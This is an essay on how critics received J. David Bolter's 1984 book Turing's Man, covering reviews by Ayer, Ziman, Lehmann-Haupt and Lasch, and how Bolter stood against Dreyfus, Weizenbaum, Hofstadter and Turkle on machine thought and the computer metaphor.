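# How J. David Bolter's Turing's Man Was Received in 1984 and Where It Stood in Early Debates about AI

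## What Turing's Man argued

*Turing's Man: Western Culture in the Computer Age* examines how computers change people's picture of themselves. J. David Bolter, a classicist who also held a master's degree in computer science, published it in 1984 with the University of North Carolina Press. *Turing's Man* argues that the computer, by promising or threatening to replace human beings, is changing how people define both themselves and nature. They come to see a human being as an "information processor" and nature as the material such a processor works on. Bolter calls anyone who accepts both definitions Turing's man, after the English mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954). He put aside the question of whether a machine could think, which philosophers and engineers had argued over for decades. The physicist John Ziman, who quoted the passage on the new definition in the London Review of Books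 in 1985, also quoted Bolter's statement that the issue is "whether humans can and will take on the qualities of digital computers".

Bolter was then teaching classics at the University of North Carolina and had been a visiting fellow in computer science at Yale, according to Christopher Lehmann-Haupt's review for the New York Times News Service, *Western Culture in the Computer Age* (1984). The book's structure draws on both fields. In chapters on space, time, language and memory, Bolter explains how the computer handles each and compares this with how Greek and later European thinkers understood it.

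Bolter kept economics in the background. He wrote that merely counting the jobs lost to automation repeats the error critics attribute to the computer itself, because it answers a question about quality with a quantity. He was more interested in how daily use of computers would slowly change the way people think. Medieval monks copied manuscripts by candlelight with a few precious volumes at hand, and he argued that these conditions influenced scholastic philosophy. A philosopher at a computer terminal would likewise "choose different problems and be satisfied with different solutions". This change was still mostly in the future. Bolter observed that in the early 1980s most laymen had never been in the same room as a computer, unless one counts video games and pocket calculators.

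Artificial intelligence (AI) already had funding and public attention. The dominant approach was symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge as explicit symbols and rules. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the journal *Daedalus* that summer, Bolter (1984) described a field that had grown within twenty years from a few professors with chess programs to research centres and start-up companies. Much of the commercial hope was for expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules of thumb to a narrow job such as diagnosing patients or judging whether a rock formation holds oil. The US Department of Defense paid for research expecting new weapons, and in 1985 the magazine Computers and People (1985) published an assessment of the "Strategic Computing Plan", the Pentagon's programme for military AI. Japan had begun its Fifth Generation project, a state-backed effort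 to build computers for AI, and a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck presented it to Americans as a challenge to the world. The programs' abilities were still modest, since they could beat any amateur at chess but none could read a newspaper and summarise it reliably.

### Turing's two papers

Turing's name is in the title because of two papers, one from 1936 and another from 1950. In the first, "On Computable Numbers", Turing described an abstract device, the Turing machine, before anyone had built a programmable computer. Bolter explains the machine by comparing it to a game, a comparison the philosopher A. J. Ayer set out at length in The New York Review of Books. A good game is self-contained. It begins from a given position and follows a finite number of rules, one of which determines when play is over.

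Bolter describes a simple Turing machine as a game whose board is a tape of cells, each holding a 0, a 1 or a blank. A marker picks out one cell at a time, and the machine is always in one of two states. In each move, the machine writes a symbol in the marked cell, shifts the marker one cell left or right, and changes its state. Play continues until a rule stops the machine, and the symbols then on the tape are the result.

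Four rules are enough, for instance, to find out whether a row of 1s is odd or even in number. The machine starts on the leftmost 1, in the state EVEN:

| State | Symbol in the cell | What the machine writes | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN | 1 | blank | moves right, goes into ODD |
| ODD | 1 | blank | moves right, goes into EVEN |
| EVEN | blank | 0 | stops |
| ODD | blank | 1 | stops |

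With three 1s on the tape, the machine goes from EVEN to ODD, back to EVEN and again to ODD, erasing each cell as it passes. It then reaches a blank cell, writes a 1 for "odd" and stops. The procedure does not depend on what the symbols stand for. Computing the thrust that will put a spacecraft into orbit, one of Bolter's own examples, takes vastly more rules and data but uses the same kinds of steps. A universal Turing machine can do the work of any other Turing machine once it has that machine's rules on its own tape, which is why one computer can run many programs.

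Bolter concedes that "machine" is an odd word for something that generates no power and only moves a marker along a tape. Ayer points out that Turing's purpose was largely negative. Turing wanted to show that some problems in logic cannot be decided by any mechanical procedure of this kind. The founding document of the computer age was therefore in large part about limits, which suits the argument Bolter went on to build.

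Turing made the comparison with people in the second paper, *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game for three players. An interrogator, alone in a room, exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. Bolter describes a simpler form, the Turing test, in which the interrogator only has to decide whether the typed answers come from a human or a machine.

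Turing predicted that in about fifty years, around 2000, programmers would be able to make computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ binary digits (some 125 megabytes) play the game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would "not have more than 70 per cent chance of making the right identification". The machine would therefore deceive the interrogator at least three times in ten. A second forecast in the paper receives less attention. Turing believed that by the end of the century, the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that a person could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

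The second forecast, about how people will talk, is closer to Bolter's subject. Dan Knox (2004), who annotated the opening chapters for a course on media theory, reads Bolter as holding that whether Turing was right about the machines hardly matters compared with how far belief in his prediction has already changed society.

### Defining technologies

Bolter argues that other machines had such an effect before the computer. In his account, a defining technology supplies an age with its main metaphors for nature and human beings, and is "always available to serve as a metaphor, example, model, or symbol". He compares it to a magnifying glass because it gathers scattered ideas into a single bright ray.

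Turing's Man argues that a technology becomes defining only if a philosopher or poet takes it up and something about its shape or motion appeals to the mind, such as the smooth turning of a spindle or the intricacy of a clock that runs by itself. Economic importance does not make a technology defining. Carpentry and masonry mattered to the ancient world about as much as spinning and pottery, but poets and philosophers found far more to say about spinning and pottery. Few thinkers, Bolter remarks, "compared the world to a lentil bean", although crop rotation and the heavy plough did more for medieval Europe than the first clocks did.

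Bolter's causal claim is moderate. He argues that technology clarifies ideas already in circulation and carries them to more people, as clocks and gears did for René Descartes's picture of a world that obeys mathematical laws. He denies that technology produces great cultural changes alone. His claim is still hard to test, because a historian identifies an age's defining technology by looking at which devices its philosophers wrote about, and those same writings cannot also prove the technology's influence. Bolter's case therefore has to rest on how closely each device matches the ideas of its age in detail.

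Bolter's devices for the ancient world are the potter's wheel and the drop spindle, a weighted stick that twists fibre into thread as it hangs and turns. Plato compared the created universe to a spindle in the myth that closes the *Republic*, and Aristotle constantly used the skilled craftsman as an example. Craftsmen worked by hand, and their work suggested a world in which someone had given form to raw material, as a potter does with clay. In a passage noted in Berneval's blog post *Pre-machine Clues to Post-machine Experience* (2008), Bolter wrote that a pottery in Athens might employ seventy men on fixed designs, but every pot still bore some trace of the person who threw it. The ancients had little desire to find new sources of power or extend their control over nature, and Bolter suspects that slavery was part of the reason.

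The weight-driven clock, developed in medieval Europe, divided time into equal units that did not depend on daylight or the seasons. According to Knox's summary, Bolter held that this habit of abstract measurement helped prepare the way for the astronomy of Copernicus and Kepler. Thinkers came to see nature as a regular mechanism open to calculation. Descartes thought of animals as clockwork, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz also compared living bodies to clockwork.

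The steam engine shifted the emphasis from regularity to power. Writers began to describe the human body as an engine that burns fuel, and physicists described the universe as a heat engine slowly running down. Bolter connects this picture with the nineteenth century's drive to master nature and with the harm industry did to workers and the land.

The computer takes something from both of these machines. Like the clock, it runs by itself in regular steps, and it also governs the engines that do the heavy work. Rockets supply the space shuttle's thrust, for example, but computers control almost every phase of the flight. People use the computer chiefly as a metaphor for the mind, however. Psychologists speak of the brain's input and output, and linguists treat language as if it were programming code. Bolter sees this metaphor as bringing together several older movements, including mathematical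 logic, structural linguistics and behavioural psychology. Plato had used the spindle as a metaphor for the heavens, and Descartes had used clockwork for the bodies of animals. The eighteenth-century philosopher Julien Offray de La Mettrie caused a scandal by extending clockwork to human minds, whereas the mind was the ordinary subject of the computer metaphor.

### Greek limits and Faustian habits

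Bolter's most unexpected claim is that computers lead their users part of the way back to the Greeks. His argument starts from the computer's limits. A Turing machine on paper may have as much tape as it needs, but a real computer has a fixed number of memory cells. One third never ends when written as a decimal, so the programmer has to cut it off somewhere and accept the error. Greek philosophers also distrusted the infinite and accepted that human achievement has limits. Programs also do much of their work in loops, repeating the same few instructions until some condition holds, and Bolter titled one section of his chapter on time "progress in circles".

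Bolter also likens programming to a craft because it rewards skill within the limits of a material. He argues that it keeps its practitioners' attention on the surface. A program either gives the right output or does not, and a user can be as content with the right output as a Greek was with the visible form of a statue.

Bolter calls the Western European type that came between the Greeks and the computer "Faustian man", after the scholar of German legend who trades his soul for knowledge and power. Faustian man seeks depth, power and endless progress. Turing's man inherits his habit of breaking every problem into smaller parts, and programming carries that habit further than ever before. But Faustian man took things apart to "get to the bottom" of them, while Turing's man, in a phrase that Lehmann-Haupt quotes, "analyzes not primarily to understand but to act". For Turing's man, knowledge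 is a skill, like throwing a pot. He shows he has it by giving the right answer to the right question, and any further depth "adds nothing to the program's operational success".

The Turing test applies this standard, since the interrogator sees only typed answers. The contrast is too neat as a description of how programmers work, because anyone looking for an error in a program has to look beneath its output. It better describes what counts as success once the search is over. The contrast also led Bolter to hope that Turing's man, who speaks of "options" where Faustian man spoke of "destiny", would make poor material for a dictator.

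Bolter gives two accounts of how a person becomes Turing's man, and they do not quite agree. His definition requires the belief that people process information and that nature consists of it. But he also warns, in words that Ayer quotes in The New York Review of Books, that "we are all liable to become Turing's men" if we work with computers closely and for long enough, because we come to think and speak in the machine's terms. A person can pick up that habit while rejecting the belief. The second account applies to many more people and is much harder to refute. Bolter did not claim to belong wholly to the new age. He wrote as a member of the last generation with the Western European outlook, and thought that generation would have to reconcile itself to successors who saw the world differently.

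### Synthetic intelligence

Bolter saw AI, in the sense of building a mind to match or replace the human one, as the latest episode in the old project of making a human being "by other than the ordinary reproductive means". The Greeks told of Pygmalion, the sculptor whose statue came to life, and people in the age of Descartes built clockwork figures. In Bolter's account, each culture tried to recreate what it took to be the essence of a person, which was first outward form, then mechanism, and, with AI, reasoning without a body.

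The book closes with an alternative that Bolter names synthetic intelligence, in which a human and a computer work together with the human in charge. Ziman, in the London Review of Books, lists the computer's contributions as encyclopedic knowledge, instant recall, strict logic and the ability to work without tiring. A program is "discrete, conventional, finite, isolated", and the world outside it is none of these things, so a person has to translate a problem from life into symbols and the resulting symbols into something people can use. Bolter calls successful programming "a movement between two modes of thought", and considers it an open question whether the formal language of computers could ever express the most pressing human problems.

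Synthetic intelligence addresses the fear that machines will replace people better than it addresses Bolter's own worry. The person in charge of the machine also works closely with it for years, which is how Bolter says someone becomes Turing's man.

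## How reviewers judged the book

The first reviews were warm. A. J. Ayer, who had introduced English readers to logical positivism in the 1930s, reviewed the book in *The New York Review of Books* on 1 March 1984 under the title "Let Us Calculate". He called it "the most illuminating book that has yet come my way" on artificial intelligence. He was glad that Bolter went beyond asking whether machines can properly be said to think, a question Ayer considered sterile, and he found Bolter's history of defining technologies convincing.

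Ayer saw Bolter as a product of both of C. P. Snow's "two cultures", the scientific and the literary, whose members Snow had described in 1959 as barely able to talk to each other. Lehmann-Haupt thought the book's success in connecting the sciences and the humanities mattered far more than its faults. He could only guess how much philosophy a computer technologist would learn from it, but as a non-specialist he found the computer "far less mysterious" after reading it. He now understood that computers are not especially good at mathematics because they cannot handle infinity. He also thought Bolter explained the Turing test far better than Andrew Hodges had in his recent biography of Turing.

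Lehmann-Haupt's one complaint about the writing was repetition. Chapter after chapter concludes that the computer both completes Western technology and leads back to ancient Greece, and he could eventually predict the result. He treated this as a minor fault that came with so much concrete detail. But it also weakens the argument, because if every trait the computer shares with the steam engine counts as a Faustian inheritance and every other trait counts as a return to the Greeks, every chapter must reach the same conclusion.

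Lehmann-Haupt was less sure about the politics. Bolter expected Turing's man to lean towards anarchy more than dictatorship, and Lehmann-Haupt wondered whether this was "whistling past the graveyard", though he admitted that it made a homely kind of sense. People who worked on AI could read the review almost at once. Frank Yellin posted it on a Stanford University bulletin board, and a reader at the research institute SRI forwarded it to net.ai, the AI discussion group on Usenet, an early network of online forums. The message has the same date as the news service's copy, 12 March 1984.

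### Finite brains and weather maps

Ayer's main objection was to Bolter's repeated emphasis on the computer's finite capacity. Ayer gave this less weight because the human brain, though complex, also has a finite number of cells. If a finite brain can think, a machine's finite capacity alone does not show that it cannot. He found a better reason to doubt that machines could think in induction, the reasoning that leads from particular cases to general conclusions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap had worked hard to reduce induction to formal rules, but there was still no adequate theory of it.

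This objection refutes the argument that a computer could never equal a mind because it is finite. But Bolter mostly uses the computer's finitude to explain how programming teaches people to work within limits. People don't learn this just from having finite brains, since Faustian man had one and still longed for the infinite.

The amount of capacity also matters, as Ayer's example of chess shows. He repeats a passage Bolter took from David Levy, a writer on computer chess. Levy put the number of possible games at more than 10¹²⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. Chess is finite, so a machine could in principle play it perfectly, but working out one perfect move would take millions of years.

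Ayer thought nobody yet knew enough to say whether a Turing machine was an adequate model of the brain. Bolter wrote in his *Daedalus* essay that summer that the digital computer was not an adequate model. In the 1940s, when nerve cells still seemed to be fairly simple processors of electrical signals, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had drawn an analogy between them and electronic components. Scientists later realised that the brain, with its dense branching connections and complex chemistry, was not a simple network of discrete logical parts. Most AI researchers had therefore given up modelling the brain by the mid-1950s and tried to model the mind instead.

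Ziman (1985) raised a broader objection in *A Billion Years a Week*, published in the London Review of Books on 19 September. Bolter had complained that a program is unlike the world outside it, and Ziman replied that the same is true of every scientific theory. No map could show reality in all its detail except reality itself, so a theorist has to select some features, draw boundaries and turn approximations into exact formulas. Newton did this with his new calculus and long arithmetic, and a scientist who runs a simulation is working in the same tradition. Ziman expected scientists to favour models that are easy to compute, but he saw no reason to refuse ideas from computing, since some of them might lead to new theories.

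He granted Bolter one point, that simulation is shallow, and illustrated it with weather forecasting. A computer takes the temperature, pressure and wind speed at points around the globe and calculates how they interact, simulating perhaps six hours of weather in half an hour. (The review's title recalls the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who lost sleep while simulating the life of a star at a billion years a week.) This produces a remarkably good weather map for a couple of days ahead. Anyone who looks at the map can see that a depression has moved in from the Atlantic, but the computer could report it only if people, who recognise such patterns, had told it what to look for.

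Weather forecasting is physics, however, and Bolter had already separated physics from AI in *Daedalus*. A physicist's model, he argued, consists of equations that a person can explore with pencil and paper, and some equations cannot be put into a computer at all. AI researchers do not have this problem, because in AI only a step-by-step procedure counts as an explanation. The physicist may use a computer to explore the model, whereas for the AI programmer the computer running the program "*is* the model". Bolter was therefore objecting to a theory of the mind that existed only in the computer, and Ziman's defence of abstraction does not answer that objection.

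The distinction between AI programs and computations such as weather forecasts is less sharp than Bolter made it. He conceded that AI researchers may also begin with pencil and paper. And a weather forecast depends on the computer almost as much as an AI program does, because nobody could do the calculations by hand in time.

### Whether Bolter approved of Turing's man

Ayer and Ziman disagreed about Bolter's attitude to AI. Ayer asked whether people should accept a machine as a person if it behaved like one, and he thought Bolter had "no hesitations on this score". He added that Bolter sometimes wrote as if human beings had already been assimilated to Turing machines. Ziman, in the London Review of Books, found Bolter "somewhat scornful of the AI movement".

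Ayer's reading draws heavily on his own views. He did not know what understanding could consist of beyond the ability to pass something like the Turing test. He was not troubled that people program machines, because human beings have a genetic code and then years of teaching. He also did not think it mattered that machines are manufactured, since a child who emerged from a test tube would be an artifact and could still grow up like anyone else.

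He found it much harder to credit a machine with feelings. He thought it improbable that machines would ever meet the standards by which people attribute experiences to one another, but he concluded that if they did, people would treat them as "persons with a peculiar constitution". More hesitantly, he suggested that people would be right to do so. He even welcomed the prospect of people feeling closer to the rest of nature, though he considered himself too old to be one of Turing's men.

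Some passages in the book support Ayer. Bolter predicted "the most complete integration of humanity and technology" in the history of Western cultures, and he told readers of his generation to reconcile themselves to their successors. He also described a prediction as if it were already happening when he wrote that the computer "is giving us" a new definition of man.

Bolter was the more sceptical of the two, though, about whether machines understand anything. In *Daedalus* he discussed the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a program's rules, written in English. The answers are good, but the person understands none of them, and Searle concluded that a computer running the same program would not understand them either. Bolter judged Searle right by the standards of analytic philosophy. He wrote that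 AI had "abandoned common sense" by confusing the simulation of understanding with the real thing.

In the essay, Bolter also described AI researchers as toymakers whose toys happened to be expensive and prestigious, and he wrote near the end that they "have, I think, gone too far". But he called their programs "often ingenious, indeed triumphs of craftsmanship", and he thought their psychology too serious to dismiss lightly. He compared the computer to an imperfect mirror that magnifies the human abilities most like information processing and shrinks the others. He wrote that the right response to the computer metaphor was "neither a complete rejection nor blind acceptance".

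Ziman was therefore closer to the truth. Bolter did not think existing machines had minds, and he did not urge anyone to become Turing's man. He expected the computer metaphor to spread whether or not AI succeeded, and Ayer mistook that expectation for approval. In the book, Bolter already describes the computer as "promising (or threatening)" to replace people, and he ends by putting a human in charge, so the *Daedalus* essay, published some months later, does not seem to record a change of mind. The publisher's description of the 2014 e-book similarly presents him as fearing that computers will weaken the culture's sense of history, while hoping for new ways of looking at creativity and intellectual freedom.

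### Lasch's political case

The historian Christopher Lasch was much more hostile in *Chip of Fools*. He reviewed Bolter's book together with *The Second Self*, Sherry Turkle's study of how people relate to computers, and used Turkle's findings against Bolter. The essay ran in The New Republic's issue of 13 and 20 August 1984, according to the University of Rochester's *Writings of Christopher Lasch*.

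Lasch began with work, noting that forecasters had promised since the 1950s that advanced technology would turn most people into skilled professionals. Instead, there was a surplus of college graduates, and most white-collar workers did essentially unskilled labour. Lasch argued that industrialists usually choose new machines to strengthen their control over the workforce, even where the machines do not make production more efficient. In his view, workers who resisted the machines of the industrial revolution had therefore understood what was at stake, and they lost a struggle they might have won. Bolter described such resistance as an attempt to "postpone the inevitable". Lasch thought this was muddled history because it presented a political defeat as the result of scientific progress.

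Bolter preferred "reforming the age of computers from within". Lasch replied that engineers had already tried to reform industrial technology from within, and had found that even the people who design machines have little say in their use. He said programming was going the same way, and quoted Turkle on older programmers who remembered when one person took a problem and crafted the whole solution, but now worked in large teams and saw only a small part of it.

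This evidence counts against Bolter's comparison of programming to a Greek craft, although Lasch did not pursue the point. Bolter could cite the large potteries of Athens in reply, but a potter there at least threw a whole pot.

Lasch also denied that computers lead people to accept limits. Bolter believed that people were becoming aware of their limitations as they compared their minds with faster machines. Lasch answered that people can acknowledge a limit and still refuse to live with it. His example was Edward Fredkin of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who sounded modest when he remarked that the human mind is most like a chimpanzee's and that people would be happier once their niche had limits. But Fredkin had also proclaimed AI the "next step in evolution", and Lasch thought such talk expressed a wish to escape human weakness by building a superior race of machines.

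Bolter could answer this criticism well, because he never credited AI researchers with accepting limits. He described their project as an attempt by man to "raise himself above the status that nature seems to have assigned him", and Lasch used those words to describe the dream he was attacking. The two men largely agreed about Fredkin. Bolter based his case for a new sense of limits more on programming itself, where memory and time run out, but he lacked evidence that running out of memory makes anyone more modest about anything else. Turkle's interviews, as Lasch reported them, suggested the opposite, since many people liked computers for a feeling of control they could not get elsewhere.

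The most general charge was that Bolter had "no interest in politics and no conception of the political context of computer technology". To say he had no conception of that context goes too far, since his *Daedalus* essay, published that same summer, opens with military funding, the hope of large profits and robots that will replace human workers. But two pages later he calls practical applications "the less interesting half of the story", which supports the charge that he had no interest in politics. He says little about who pays for computers or who decides what they are for. If the computer age is inevitable, as he thought, older readers can only get used to it.

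Lasch's own theory also has a gap. He called technology a mirror of society and denied that it was a revolutionary force in its own right. An accurate mirror would not change anyone, yet Lasch was clearly worried that people who spent their days with computers were coming to think of themselves as machines. Bolter's image of a distorting mirror explains that worry better.

### Other reviews and later readers

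Publications in many fields reviewed the book. Paul Delany's review, "Socrates, Faust, Univac", appeared in The New York Times Book Review on 18 March 1984. Walsh's *Book Review* (1985) appeared in the Computer/Law Journal, and *Our computers, our selves*, by the sociologist Craig Calhoun (1986), paired Bolter with Turkle, as Lasch had. A. M. Andrew reviewed the paperback for Robotica in 1987, and the History of European Ideas published a review in 1988.

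A home-computer magazine also reviewed the £3.95 Pelican paperback, and the website Spectrum Computing preserves the text. The anonymous reviewer admired the book but asked whether "we really need to know" all this history, then wondered if he or she had gone "too far down the path of Turing's man" to care about the past. This half-joking remark from one reviewer describes the loss of historical sense that Bolter feared. The reviewer also concluded that computers would end up controlling people, as clocks had, but was unsure whether Bolter agreed, and warned that the book would not suit players of computer games.

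The magazine's account of Turing follows Ayer's almost word for word, including a dictionary definition of the Turing machine. The British editions probably carried a version of Ayer's review as a foreword, since the London Review of Books credits the Duckworth hardback to both him and Bolter. If so, many British readers were introduced to the book by Ayer, who had misjudged Bolter's attitude.

Later readers came largely from media studies. In *Computable Culture and the Closure of the Media Paradigm*, a review of Lev Manovich's *The Language of New Media* (2000), William Warner counts Bolter among the scholars who tried to define what sets digital media apart. Warner credits him with the traits "discrete, conventional, finite, and isolated", and thinks such lists bring diminishing returns when critics apply them generally. In *Turing's Man*, those words described only computer programs.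 Warner prefers Manovich's account of "transcoding", in which the computer's ways of organising information gradually reshape cultural categories, though that idea is close to Bolter's own. The book has also had readers in the art world, and the research pages of the exhibition documenta 13 include a summary of it.

Knox, in his 2004 course notes, at first saw little new in the book and placed its arguments in the "McLuhanesque vein of technological determinism", the view that technology drives social and cultural change by itself. Critics often attribute this view to the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, with whom Lasch had also compared Bolter. Knox then defended the book for connecting the computer's inner workings to habits of thought in detail, and recommended it to newcomers. The charge of determinism fails in its strict form, because Bolter denied that technology alone produces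 great cultural changes. He also wrote in *Daedalus* that social conventions, poets and philosophers help shape each age's view of the mind. The charge fits better where he warns that anyone who works closely with computers for long enough is liable to become Turing's man, because this attributes the change almost entirely to the machine and gives little weight to what its users believed beforehand.

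## Where Bolter differed from Weizenbaum, Dreyfus, Turkle and Hofstadter

By 1984, philosophers and computer scientists had been arguing about AI for two decades. Bolter wrote in his *Daedalus* essay that two of the field's opponents, Joseph Weizenbaum and Hubert Dreyfus, found the computer metaphor "absurd or dangerous, or both". Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley, thought that rules could never capture human intelligence. Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was more concerned with work that people should not hand over to machines.

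Two other writers, Douglas Hofstadter and Sherry Turkle, were friendlier to computers. Hofstadter, a computer scientist at Indiana University, had won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). Turkle, a sociologist at MIT, published *The Second Self* in the same year as *Turing's Man*. The five writers disagreed about whether a machine can think, whether the computer metaphor harms people, and what kind of evidence would settle either question.

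### Whether a machine can think

Dreyfus's answer was no, if the machine is a digital computer running a program. Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, traced the hope of reducing thought to rules back to the Greeks and argued that it leaves out how people discover what is relevant. Their bodies, skills and needs already make some things in a situation stand out, so they do not collect neutral facts and then sort them.

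Dreyfus argued that a programmer could not reproduce human needs by giving a machine a list of goals ranked by importance, because human needs become definite only when something satisfies them. A man who falls in love did not need that particular woman beforehand, so nobody could have listed this need in advance. Once he needs her, everything else in his life takes on a new meaning.

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, had already attacked Dreyfus's earlier papers in a long and angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus took the failure of one algorithm as proof that no algorithm could do the job. He also enjoyed reporting that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of the papers was in press. His best reply was to Dreyfus's question of how a determinate process could produce an experience of indeterminacy.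 Papert wrote that one could equally well ask how small neural activity produces an experience of largeness.

The 1972 argument about needs concerns every possible program, so the complaint about particular algorithms does not apply to it. The reply about largeness still does, because fixed steps in a machine's circuits do not by themselves show that its goals must be fixed too. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1992) declared that AI built on facts and rules had reached a dead end, but he conceded that nobody had proved it impossible.

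Hofstadter's theory of the mind depends on this separation of levels. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he argued that rigid rules at a low level can produce flexible thought at a higher one. Neurons fire mechanically, yet their combined activity forms patterns that stand for concepts, including a concept of the self. He compared the brain to an ant colony, which responds intelligently to its surroundings even though no single ant knows much. He concluded that a machine could think, but that AI researchers were working at the wrong level because they wrote rules for the concepts themselves.

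Hofstadter developed this criticism in a 1982 report, *Artificial Intelligence: Subcognition as Computation*. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time needed to recognise one's mother. Hofstadter replied that everything of interest happens in less time than that.

His theory also led him to a bad forecast. *Gödel, Escher, Bach* speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it would rather talk about poetry. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled finding this far-fetched even in 1979. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, could only play chess. Hofstadter remained an outsider, and The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I.* (2013) quotes his complaint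 that "very few people are interested in how human intelligence works". By 2023, however, neural networks had shaken his views so badly that he said the prospect of AI overtaking people terrified him.

Weizenbaum took a position between these two. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer might become, but he denied that it could share the experiences that give human language much of its meaning. When a shy young man asks someone to dinner, he argued, a computer might represent the meaning of his words but could not understand the longing behind them. In an introduction written in 1979, Dreyfus objected that this conceded nearly everything. If ordinary conversation depends on a shared human life, he argued, a computer cannot properly understand the invitation either. If conversation does not depend on it, Weizenbaum had no principled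 place to draw a line and was left with only a "moralistic position."

Bolter declined to take sides in what he called a "sterile debate", and he explained why by discussing Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about answering questions in Chinese. Searle had added that nobody should expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything, just as nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave people drenched.

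The main reply, according to Grabiner's *Computers and the Nature of Man* (1986), was that the whole system, including the book of rules, understands Chinese even if the person does not. Hofstadter also took up the comparison with the weather in *A Coffeehouse Conversation on the Turing Test* (1981), a dialogue in which one of three students argues that a simulated hurricane does contain wind and rain for an observer who knows how to look at it.

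Bolter thought that such arguments might never be settled on their merits. Even if Searle was right, AI might win "simply by sweeping away its opponents". More and more people were working with simulations, trying out options and judging them by their results. They would come to accept that knowing Chinese means giving good answers in Chinese, and would no longer find Searle's question compelling. Socrates, the Christian theologians and Descartes had each recast the question of what knowledge is, and programmers could do the same.

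This is the strongest case for Bolter's refusal to answer. It explains how a belief about the mind can spread even if nobody has shown it to be true, and the explanation holds however good the programs become. But Bolter could not avoid the question altogether. He said the computer is a mirror that distorts, and nobody can tell that a mirror distorts without some other knowledge of the face. Bolter needed a view of what minds are like to say what the computer metaphor leaves out, and he never defended one.

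### The shopping network

Bolter's account of how AI programs store knowledge partly indicates his view. He thought that AI had no model apart from the computer itself, so he concluded that it rests on a technological metaphor. Physicists may compare an electric current to water in a pipe or an atom to a small solar system, but their equations work without these comparisons. AI, however, depends on the comparison between mind and machine to convince people. If people lost their excitement about computers, Bolter wrote, the AI project would no longer convince or threaten anyone.

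His example is a program that represents knowledge about shopping. The programmer writes "shopping" inside a circle on a sheet of paper, then adds circles for food, clothes and car shopping and draws a line from each to the first. Shopping for food divides into driving to the grocery store, getting a basket and loading it with vegetables. People also drive to the clothing store and the drugstore, so several lines meet at the circle for driving. Driving divides into starting the car, pulling out of the driveway and turning onto the main street. The programmer can even add one person's memories of particular shopping trips by joining more circles to the right places.

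The programmer then copies the drawing into the computer. Each circle becomes an item of data, and each line becomes a pointer, which the program uses to find another item. To answer a question about what people buy in a grocery store, the program follows the pointers from one item to the next.

Each circle contains only a label, and all the meaning lies in the connections. The word "vegetable" means something to the programmer, but the machine stores it as a string of ones and zeroes, and replacing that string everywhere with another would not change how the program runs. Emotions can have circles too, but only with explicit links to other circles. Anything "hidden or unverbalized", Bolter concluded, "slips through the interstices of that graph".

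He contrasted this with psychoanalysis, which he considered perhaps the most influential psychology of the past hundred years. Freud explained people's actions by instincts and repressed memories beneath the rational mind, and suggested that the analyst could never uncover all of them. The AI programmer "does 'reach bottom,' almost immediately", because nothing lies beneath the labels and links. When programmers simulated paranoia, they treated it as another form of information processing. Bolter also quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who thought a theorem stops seeming deep once someone really understands its proof. Bolter disagreed, because physicists find the world stranger the more they understand subatomic particles.

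The example shows what symbolic AI left out of its descriptions, but not that people have depths of the kind Freud described. Bolter himself calls depth a metaphor, so he is judging one metaphor by another. The example also does not show that every computer model must be shallow. In Hofstadter's theory, the circles would be the product of a great deal of underlying activity that no programmer had labelled.

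Dreyfus also thought such networks inadequate, but for a different reason. In his view, knowing how to shop is mostly a skill, and a programmer who tries to turn that skill into facts will never finish adding circles. He therefore expected the program to fail, whereas Bolter thought it might work well enough for people to stop asking for anything deeper.

### Whether the computer metaphor does harm

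Weizenbaum's fears began with ELIZA, a program he wrote in the mid-1960s that held typed conversations in English. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers. Such therapists often turn a client's statements back into questions. Berry (2023) explains in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum chose this kind of conversation because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world.

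ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords, took the highest-ranking one and applied a rule that rearranged the user's words into a reply. "Everybody" ranked above "I" because people who complain about everybody usually have someone particular in mind. If the program found no keyword, it could return to a topic the user had introduced earlier with "my". In the published example, a young woman mentions that her boyfriend made her come here. Much later she types "Bullies", and the program asks whether this has anything to do with her boyfriend. The program had only retrieved a stored phrase, though the question seems perceptive. *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (Berry and Ciston, 2024) describes archive drafts that suggest someone tidied the transcript for publication.

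Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him build ELIZA, yet after typing a few sentences to it, she asked him to leave the room. Some psychiatrists urged him to develop the program for treating patients. Weizenbaum concluded that even a short exposure to a simple program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". He was also shocked by what the enthusiasm implied about how people saw themselves. A psychiatrist who thought this program could do a therapist's job, he reasoned, must already have had a very mechanical idea of therapy.

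*Computer Power and Human Reason* made a moral argument. Weizenbaum allowed that computers could make legal and psychiatric decisions, and might even get some of them right, but "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he had already warned that nobody is responsible any longer for a computer's output. He also proposed that scientists should refuse two kinds of research: work that ought to disgust any civilised person, such as connecting an animal's brain to a computer, and work with irreversible and partly unforeseeable effects, such as automatic speech recognition. Stephen Downes, a writer on educational technology, admires Weizenbaum's call for moral limits on science but finds these criteria weaker. The second would rule out a great deal of research, since few important inventions have entirely foreseeable effects.

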